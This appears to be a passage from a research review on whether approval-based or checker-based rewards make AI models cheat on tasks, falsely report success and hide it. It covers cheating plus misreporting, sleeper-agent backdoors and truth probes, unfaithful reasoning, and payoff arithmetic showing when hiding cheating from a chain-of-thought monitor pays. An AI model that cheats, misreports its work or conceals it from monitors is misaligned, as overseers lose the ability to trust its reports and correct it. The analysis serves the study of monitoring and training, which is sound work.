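The competing view is that training rewards models for work that looks good to us. This fits the false reports better, because a claim of success can impress a person or an AI judge but can't change the result of a unit test. An incident that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 also supports this view. According to Phan and colleagues, the company rolled back a training run after agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions never mentioned. The agents also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. An AI judge or a reward model probably scored those disclaimers, since the scorer presumably read prose. But excessive disclaimers are not lies, so the case is clearer evidence that models can learn to write for a judge than that they learn to deceive one.

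Both readings could be true of a single training task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns 1 point if its code passes the tests and up to 0.5 from an AI judge that reads only its final message. The judge gives a confident report of success a higher score than an admission of failure.

| What the agent does | Tests | Judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that it failed | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
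| Copies the answer and says so | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Copies the answer and claims to have solved the problem | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Here the checker rewards copying, and the judge rewards lying about it. Without the judge, copying would still earn a point, but the lie would earn nothing more. An auditor who only sees the trained agent copy an answer and claim credit for it can't tell which reward produced which behavior, and the developers of the audited models don't publish the actual mix of rewards they use.

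The design of the audits may overstate the importance of the checker. AISI's flags, METR's hidden tests and most of *CheatBench* put an agent in a computer environment with a definite goal, often with a program that checks whether the agent has succeeded. Such tasks closely resemble verifiable-reward training. Suppose a model exploits half of its opportunities, whether they involve fooling a program or pleasing a person. An audit with 90 opportunities to fool a program and 10 to please a person would record 45 failures of the first kind and 5 of the second, although the model is equally prone to both.

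*CheatBench* includes one category on sycophancy, or pleasing people, and its results don't closely follow those in the other categories. Grok 4.7 has the highest overall score and Claude Opus 5.5 the lowest, yet their sycophancy scores are 11 and 10. This may mean sycophancy and cheating have partly different causes, but *CheatBench* measured sycophancy in chat and most of the cheating in agent tasks, so the difference could also come from the setting.

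Comparing developers doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards, because each agent in the main *CheatBench* results ran in its own developer's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. When Phan and colleagues moved six models to a common harness, Muse Spark 1.3 went from the lowest average cheating rate of the six, 41.6 percent, to the highest, 96.6 percent. The model and its training were the same in both cases, so a low score in the main results may be due as much to the harness as to the rewards.

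Comparisons over time are a little more informative. On four matched tasks, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the planted clues than newer models did, and cheated less often after finding one. Greater skill at searching files could explain why newer models find more clues, but not why they cheat more often after finding one. That increase could come from more training on automatically scored agent tasks, changes in preference training, or changes in how strongly developers reward persistence. OpenAI is better placed than any of these auditors to separate these causes in GPT-6.1 Astra, because it knows which rewards changed between that model and its predecessor.

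## Which kind of reward leads to better-hidden deception

Audits can count only the cheating and lying that somebody notices, so if one kind of reward made deception harder to notice, models trained on it would look more honest than they are. Researchers have looked for hidden discrepancies between a model's internal activations and its answer, between its written reasoning and its actions, and between its account of itself and the record. These studies rarely vary only the reward, so they can't directly show whether human feedback or automated checks lead to better-hidden deception. They are more useful for testing a common argument about where the pressure to conceal comes from.

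### Reading the truth from activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads some piece of information from them. To build a simple truth probe, researchers run the model on statements that they know to be true or false and record the activations $h$ at one layer. They subtract the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones, and score new text by how far its activations point in that direction:

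$$w = \bar{h}_{\text{true}} - \bar{h}_{\text{false}} \qquad \text{score} = w \cdot h$$

A score above some cutoff counts as "true". If a model asserts something that its activations mark as false, its answer may conceal what the model represents internally.

Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe can have a high AUROC even if its cutoff is in the wrong place.

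Wen and colleagues, whose models learned to convince evaluators of wrong answers, tested whether a probe could detect those answers. They started from a method that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic had used on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a trigger appears in the prompt. The method needs only two short texts, in which a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers yes in one and no in the other. The difference between the model's activations on the two texts gives a direction, and the probe scores each program by the model's activations along it. MacDiarmid and colleagues' probe detected the sleeper agent's flawed programs with an AUROC of 99.3 percent.

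Wen and colleagues replaced the simple direction with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result. Their probe also worked well on the sleeper agent, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. They conclude that detectors which catch planted deception may fail on misleading output that arises without being planted. They mention programs when describing the test, so they probably used the model rewarded for passing two simple unit tests. If so, the result doesn't show that training on human feedback makes deception harder to detect with a probe.

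Bottman and Oblomkov got the opposite result on the logic puzzles where some models ended up bluffing. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a linear probe on the activations of a model that was then 99 percent honest. They applied the same probe, without adjusting it, to ten models that had since learned to claim that nearly every goal follows from the given rules. The probe still separated the puzzles where the goal follows from those where it doesn't, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99.

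However, its original cutoff no longer worked. It now labeled 55 to 98 percent of the goals that don't follow as following, in line with the models' false answers. A small example with invented scores shows how both results can be true.

| | Goal follows | Goal doesn't follow | Cutoff at 0 labels as following | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 and 4 | −3 and −1 | The first pair | 1 |
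| After the collapse | 5 and 7 | 1 and 3 | Both pairs | 1 |

All the scores have moved up, but their order is unchanged. A developer who kept the old cutoff would miss most of the bluffs, but could catch them again by using some puzzles with known answers to choose a higher cutoff.

The shift also complicates the claim that the probe detects the truth. Before training, the model's answer and the truth nearly always agreed, so a probe fitted then could be detecting either whether the goal follows or whether the model is about to answer that it does. The upward shift may reflect the model's new answers, while the remaining separation may reflect its knowledge of the puzzle. In the runs that ended honest, including those that had fallen and recovered, the old cutoff still classified at least 91 percent of puzzles correctly.

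### Why the two probes can't settle the question

The experiments differ in almost every respect that matters, so these results do not show that reward from human approval hides the truth from a probe while reward from an automated checker leaves it readable.

| | Wen and colleagues | Bottman and Oblomkov |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Probably contest programming | Logic puzzles |
| Material used to fit the probe | Yes-or-no answers about being a helpful AI | The task's own two kinds of puzzle |
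| Probe | Small neural network | Linear, fixed before training |
| Evidence that the model could tell true from false | None reported | 99 percent correct on the puzzles at stake before training |
| Result | Near chance | AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99 |

The evidence about what the model knew matters most, because a model that doesn't know the truth has nothing to hide. A model with 7 billion parameters that writes a wrong solution to a hard contest problem may not represent whether the solution is wrong. In that case, no probe could detect the error from the activations, however honest or dishonest the model is. The sleeper agent is a much easier target because a trigger switches it between two ways of working, and a probe might detect the switch. The puzzle model had shown before training that it could tell the two kinds of puzzle apart.

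The material used to fit the probe also favors the second experiment. A question about being a helpful AI has little to do with whether a program handles every input. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Taufeeque and colleagues on models trained with verifiable rewards. In that work, probes fitted to the task's own domain separated hacked code from honest code much better than general deception probes did. The weak result on the misleading programs could therefore come from a poorly matched probe, from the model not representing the programs as misleading, or from both.

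A fairer version would start by fitting a probe on correct and incorrect programs from the model before training. If that probe failed too, there would be no evidence that the model had knowledge to hide. If it worked, researchers could train one copy on human judgments and another on tests, then compare how much the probe still recovers from each.

A result in a finished chat model suggests that such information can stay readable even after training on many kinds of data. *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, which examines models that silently depart from a document they have to summarize, also analyzed the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B. When the model read a document with a claim it disputed, its activations differed from those for an agreeable version of the same document mainly along one direction. The activations therefore marked the conflict, even though the summary left it out. Removing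 the component along that direction made 11 of 12 unfaithful summaries faithful. The sample of 30 documents is small, and the researchers caution that the direction also seems to carry information about tone and attribution.

### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

Written reasoning is easier to inspect than activations, and an automated checker normally doesn't score it. But the model may reach its answer without using the reasoning, or the reasoning may be too vague for a reader to follow. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) measured both problems before and after training with verifiable rewards.

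For the first, they cut the chain of thought off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens and make the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model then gives to the answer it reached with its full reasoning, and let $p_T$ be the probability after all of it. Causal importance is the average difference between the two, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS), which is 0 for identical probabilities:

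$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

If a model writes a chain of four tokens and gives its answer a probability of 0.2 after each of the first two and 0.9 after each of the last two, the divergences are about 0.40, 0.40, 0 and 0 (using base-2 logarithms). The score is their average, 0.20. If the probability is 0.9 from the first token on, the score is 0, which means the model had effectively settled on its answer before it wrote out the reasoning.

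To measure the second, sufficiency, a stronger model (GPT-4o-mini) reads the reasoning with any statement of the answer removed. It tries to solve the problem twice, once with the question and once without. The reasoning scores 1 if both answers match and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient because reasoning can pass it while skipping steps, but reasoning that fails it gives a reader very little to check.

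Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzle tasks, using a program that scored only the answers. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where training had raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. On a matrix puzzle, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a general plan that never listed the intermediate matrices.

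Such reasoning is uninformative but may not be hiding anything. Yu and colleagues also trained the model to answer without any reasoning. On the tasks where both scores had ended low, these direct answers were on average about 5 points more accurate than the answers of the model trained to reason. Most likely, the model didn't need the written steps, so nothing in training kept them useful. Anyone who relied on those steps to monitor the model would still be misled.

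The problem was fairly easy to fix. On eight of the worst tasks, the researchers first had the model imitate worked explanations from OpenAI's o3-mini and then ran the same automated training. With 64 explanations, causal importance ended around 0.4 instead of 0.05, sufficiency rose from less than 0.1 to about 0.65, and accuracy improved. Adding either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward also made the reasoning more useful, without worked examples or any loss of accuracy. The model might have earned the sufficiency reward by just repeating the question, but the gain remained under a stricter version of the measure that removed paraphrases of the question.

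No model in the main comparison was trained on human feedback, so the study can't show which kind of reward damages reasoning more. It does show that rewarding correct answers doesn't prevent the reasoning from becoming uninformative.

### Reasoning that a monitor can use

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found a more favorable pattern with a different measure. They inserted hints into questions and had a second language model, the monitor, judge from the first model's reasoning whether the hint had influenced its answer. The score is the share of influenced answers the monitor catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it clears. A monitor that catches 70 percent and clears 80 percent scores 0.56, while one that flags every answer scores 0 because it clears none.

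Researchers trained two small reasoning models for 800 steps, rewarding only correct answers and format. In the first 300 steps, the monitorability score rose by as much as 0.17 on tasks that required following detailed instructions, but by at most 0.06 on science problems. Later gains were small, and on mathematics the best later score was 0.04 below the early peak. These figures compare the best score in each period, so they somewhat overstate the benefit of training. Better task performance did not reliably come with better monitorability.

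The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Xiong and colleagues link the improvement mainly to more uniform responses and greater attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depend more on the reasoning. A model can therefore mention a hint more often in its chain of thought even when that reasoning is mostly commentary on an answer it reached another way. Xiong and colleagues also started with models that had already learned to reason at length, while Yu and colleagues started with models that had not.

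Results from models that handle images as well as text are less encouraging. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning often reduced the share of responses in which the reasoning was correct and agreed with the answer. Even when the researchers gave credit only for correct answers with consistent reasoning, the models could still learn shortcuts.

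### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

Some reasoning omits a trick that the model uses, which is closer to concealment. Golechha and colleagues saw this in models that learned to cheat on programming tests. The model would work on the problem in its chain of thought as though it meant to solve it, then use a trick it had never mentioned, even though the prompt required the reasoning to be faithful to the output.

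They suspected a standard ingredient of reinforcement learning called a KL penalty. It charges the model for drifting away from the way it wrote before training:

$$\text{objective} = \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo models left the trick out of their reasoning more often with $\beta = 0.02$ than with no penalty. The smaller model cheated at similar rates in both runs.

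A possible reason is that the starting model would rarely write a paragraph planning to cheat, so writing one increases the penalty for drifting from that model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that openly planning the trick adds 30 units of drift, while ordinary reasoning followed by the same trick adds 10. With $\beta = 0.02$, the penalties are 0.6 and 0.2. Both versions pass the tests and earn the same reward, so the one with innocent-looking reasoning scores 0.4 higher after the penalty. Training therefore favors leaving out the plan, even if nobody reads the reasoning. With $\beta = 0$, the two versions score the same.

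The evidence for this link is thin. Golechha and colleagues don't claim to have established it, because they ran only two experiments, each with one random seed. In one sentence of their appendix, they also call the run with the higher penalty "better", which contradicts the captions of both figures. In a separate experiment, the larger Olmo model cheated without mentioning it after a training procedure that set the penalty to zero. If that setting carried over, the penalty can't be the only cause.

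The penalty also doesn't depend on who scores the answers, since developers can apply it in human-feedback training too. If one model is trained with a judge and another with a checker, and the two runs also differ in $\beta$, readers could easily attribute omissions to the judge or checker when $\beta$ may be responsible.

Preference-trained models can also fail to disclose what they are doing. In the Tulu 3 models, what *Emergent Unfaithfulness* calls silent inversion became very common after preference training. The model summarizes a document as claiming the opposite of what it claims and gives no sign of having changed anything. Asking models to reason first did not generally help. When Llama 3.1 70B reasoned first, its gap in faithfulness between documents it agreed with and documents it disputed grew from 26.1 to 40.7 percentage points.

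When GPT-4o changed a claim, its reasoning typically discussed structure and style without mentioning whether the claim was true. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually argued that the source was misinformation and then declined to report it. The study describes the second pattern as the most dangerous in practice because such reasoning looks responsible to a monitor. But a reader can at least learn from it that the model objects to the source, which GPT-4o's reasoning would not reveal. Both models' developers combine several rewards in training, so the difference can't be attributed to any one reward.

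### Asking the model

The simplest test of concealment is to ask a model directly what it did and compare its reply with a record of its actions. The audited models in the UK institute's hacking tests did not consistently admit what they had done, but their developers had mixed several rewards in training, so the results don't show which reward was responsible. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reported that OLMo 3's self-explanations improved, but this is only loosely related to admitting misconduct, because a model could accurately describe how it chooses between two answers and still deny having opened a file with the solution.

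Whether a model admits something depends partly on how much reward it would lose by doing so. OpenAI reported fewer deceptive answers after rewarding GPT-5 for saying when a task was impossible. That admission loses little, since no honest attempt could have succeeded. But a model that has cheated successfully could lose its reward by reporting honestly, because its work has already passed the check. If neither the checker nor a judge scores the reply to "Did you follow the rules?", the reply depends on habits the model learned elsewhere, so a false denial is weak evidence of which reward produced the cheating.

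### The argument about visible text

The argument against rewarding approval is that a change in wording can raise the score from a person or reward model but not from a unit test. Rewarding approval would therefore train models to hide their faults from people, while training with a checker would leave those faults visible.

Some of the evidence fits. Wen and colleagues' models argued for wrong answers more convincingly when the reward came from a judge who couldn't check the passage than when it came from an answer key. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* suggests that Tulu 3's silent inversions arose because the pairs used in preference training had marked faithful summaries of objectionable documents as the worse answer. Rebuilding the pairs so that the faithful summary won, and repeating only that stage, reduced the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

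But the same experiment is evidence against blaming preference training itself. Both versions learned from preferences, and changing which answer was preferred halved the problem. The reward model for Tulu 3 also preferred faithful responses overall, though less often on safety-related documents (78.6 percent of pairs) than on subjective ones (97.4 percent). Rewarding a model for its visible text can therefore favor disclosure if the judge values disclosure and can compare the text with the source.

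The other half of the argument is right that a checker's reward doesn't depend on the prose, but training on that reward can still make false reports more common. The update reinforces everything in a successful response, including sentences that had no effect on the reward. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at a programming task pass, all by cheating, and that 3 of those 4 describe the work as an ordinary solution. The checker gives all four the same advantage, so it doesn't favor misleading descriptions over honest ones among responses that cheat. But the update makes all four responses more common, including the three false reports that accompany the cheating.

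The loss of useful reasoning that Yu and colleagues measured also occurs because a checker doesn't score prose. A monitor may find nothing in the chain of thought, but training hasn't selected the reasoning to reassure that monitor, and other evidence such as activations or file logs may still show what happened. When training rewards approval, the text can become both less informative and more reassuring. This is a reason to expect better-hidden deception from approval, though neither the probe results nor the reasoning studies test this directly.

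Approval doesn't put equal pressure on everything the model writes, either. A judge who sees only the final answer puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought. Some pressure may still reach it indirectly, because the same network produces both, and Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments showed that pressure on one kind of answer can carry over to another.

### When cheating carries a penalty

Developers who discover cheating usually change the reward. They may add a penalty whenever a monitor detects cheating. Critics of the argument about visible text reply that this penalty restores the pressure to conceal, no matter who scores the main task.

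Let honest work earn $H$ and successful cheating earn $C$, with $C$ larger. A monitor catches open cheating with probability $d_{\text{open}}$ and hidden cheating with the lower probability $d_{\text{hidden}}$, and each detection costs $\lambda$. Hidden cheating then earns more than honest work as long as

$$\lambda < \frac{C - H}{d_{\text{hidden}}}$$

The average rewards below use invented values: 0.4 for honest work, 1 for cheating, and detection rates of 90 and 30 percent.

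| Strategy | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Open cheating | 1 | 0.1 | −1.7 |
| Hidden cheating | 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Without a penalty, hiding has no advantage. A penalty of 1 makes open cheating the worst choice and hidden cheating the best, so the developer would see less cheating even though the incentive to cheat remained. Any penalty above 2 makes honest work the best choice, but only while the monitor catches 30 percent of hidden cases. If that rate fell to 5 percent, the penalty would have to exceed 12.

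The inequality is the same whether a unit test, a customer or a reward model awards $C$, so the reply is right about the incentive. Experiments on training against monitors and lie detectors have had mixed results. Xiong and colleagues cite cases in which such training made reasoning less informative, while Bottman and Oblomkov cite one in which a detector stayed largely reliable.

The inequality describes only the incentive, and training may not produce the behavior it favors. A model has to cheat and hide it at least occasionally before the reward can reinforce doing so, and honest work has to succeed often enough to compete. Bottman and Oblomkov's payoff condition had the same limitation, since the course of a run also depended on how quickly honest attempts improved.

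Penalties also differ in how easily a model can avoid them by hiding its violations. Shen's penalty for tool-using agents was based on a complete record of their actions, so hidden and open violations were equally likely to be penalized, whatever the agent wrote. When a penalty is based on reading the chain of thought, the model can lower its chance of detection by changing what it writes there.

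Rewarding a model based on its chain of thought doesn't have to make the reasoning worse, as Yu and colleagues' sufficiency reward showed. Their second model also read the chain of thought, but it rewarded reasoning from which a reader could work out an answer. A monitor that deducts points for admissions of cheating instead discourages candid reasoning, because the model gets a lower reward for admitting to cheating than for staying silent. An automated reader supplied part of the reward in both cases, so the source of the reward matters less here than how much reward the model loses by being candid.

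A developer who wants candid reasoning can therefore base penalties on logs that the model can't edit, and read the chain of thought without scoring it. However, cheating that appears only in the reasoning then goes unpunished. Some pressure to hide cheating would also remain. If the developer changes the training whenever the reasoning shows cheating, and repeats this until the reasoning looks clean, they are still selecting models by what they write, and a model can pass by cheating without mentioning it.
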